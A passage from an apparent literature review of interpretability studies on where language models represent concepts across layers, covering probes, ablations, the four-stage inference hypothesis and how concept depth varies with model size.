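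The first three families are older than the other two, so the study can't separate the effect of family from the effects of model age, design and training data. The evidence from Gemma 2 is especially weak. Removing a single direction had little effect, while patching activations recovered the concept almost completely, so the ablations may have missed most of that model's representation of the concept. All of these tests measure the geometry of the activations. In a small trial that measured next-token predictions instead, ablating at the peak did no better than ablating at a matched control layer.

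Even where the layer matters, the peak may not be the best place to measure a direction. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts through 29 models and found that a concept's direction changed substantially within a zone, with an average cosine similarity of 0.285 between the directions at the zone's first and last layers. The direction measured just past a zone outperformed the one measured at the zone's peak in 341 of 493 cases. It did better than directions from control layers at matched depth in only 263 cases, which is close to chance, so the advantage came from measuring later in the network and not from the edge of the zone itself.

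### Regions that families share

The evidence agrees better on broad regions. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that all models go through four stages of inference:

1. **Detokenization:** early layers combine tokens with their local context.
2. **Feature engineering:** the model builds up features of the text. Probe accuracy and patching effects rise, but there is little progress towards the next token.
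3. **Prediction ensembling:** the model favours some next tokens and suppresses others.
4. **Residual sharpening:** the last layers remove features that would add noise to the prediction.

The evidence for the proposal comes partly from experiments that delete layers or swap neighbouring ones. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, reports that models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy on the likeliest next token after these changes, and that changing the first and last layers did the most damage. It presents the stages as a hypothesis.

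Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, studied abstract rules using word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. They trained probes on one vocabulary and tested them on the other. In their main case, from the Qwen3 family, the rule was also easiest to read from the outputs of the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify. They report the same general pattern in other families, but the exact profile across layers depended on the measure. A score based on MLP outputs alone changed gradually with depth, while adding attention produced a clearer peak somewhat past the middle.

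Zhang and colleagues also found that removing selected middle-layer components lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks more than removing others, although the deletion study found models robust to losing middle layers. Both results can hold if multi-step problem solving depends more on those layers than predicting the next word of ordinary text does.

These studies agree on where functions sit only to within about a third of the network. Early layers assemble words, middle layers hold the most general features, and late layers prepare the output. None of the studies fixes a boundary to within a few layers. Models that use the same region may not use the same mechanism, as the dispute over attention-based recall in Qwen illustrates.

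A broad claim about where models represent a text's language can hold across families even when the peak layer varies widely. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to identify the language at all 268 layers of six models. Accuracy rose by an average of 76 percentage points at the first layer and mostly stayed high afterward, with Chinese the main exception. They then recorded where the largest share of the vocabulary aligned with each language's direction. For German, this peak was at a relative depth of 0.00 in GPT-OSS-20B, 0.19 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.00 in Llama-3.1-8B. For English, it was at 0.06 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 in OpenMath2-8B, the same model after further training on mathematics.

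### Concept depth and model size

It is harder to say whether larger models represent a concept at a different relative depth. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes for nine tasks at every layer of nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. They recorded the relative depths of a jumping point and a converging point. The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times the previous layer's, and the converging point is where accuracy levels off. They define the converging point as the last layer where accuracy changes by less than 3%. Taken literally, that would be the final layer for any curve that ends flat, so the published values presumably mark where a curve first levels off.

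They conclude that models grasp simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. For example, probes could detect in early layers whether statements about cities were true, while probe accuracy on questions that need several reasoning steps peaked in the middle layers and rarely passed 70%. The general rule is less certain, because they sorted tasks into easy and complex partly by the shape of the same probe curves. Judged by how well three chat models answered, a set of common-knowledge claims was the second-hardest task, yet probe accuracy on it levelled off early. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* also found that the depth of processing did not change with the complexity of the input, though it used interventions rather than probes.

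Within a family, Jin and colleagues found that accuracy tended to level off at a shallower relative depth in larger models. Part of this could be because larger models often have more layers. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers and the 13B version has 40, so if accuracy levelled off at layer 8 in both, the relative depth would fall from 0.25 to 0.20. This would happen if the early layers of the two models matched one to one. Two pairs of Qwen models in the study have equal numbers of layers (24 for 0.5B and 1.8B, 40 for 4B and 14B), and comparing the models within each pair would separate the effect of size from that of depth.

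There were exceptions. In Qwen, accuracy on a coin-flip task levelled off at a later layer in larger models, and on film reviews that layer shifted in both directions as model size increased. The coin-flip task had only 100 test items, so each accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points. The levelling-off layer is defined by accuracy changes of 3%, so noise alone could move it. Models of similar size from different families reached similar peak accuracy but levelled off at different layers.

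Studies have not found a consistent effect of model size. The peak for truth stayed near a relative depth of 0.4 in the Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, although a property that models compute in a fixed number of early layers should peak at a smaller relative depth in a deeper network. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Henry, in the study of allocation zones, tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so there is the least evidence for 80-layer networks, where the matching rules disagree most.
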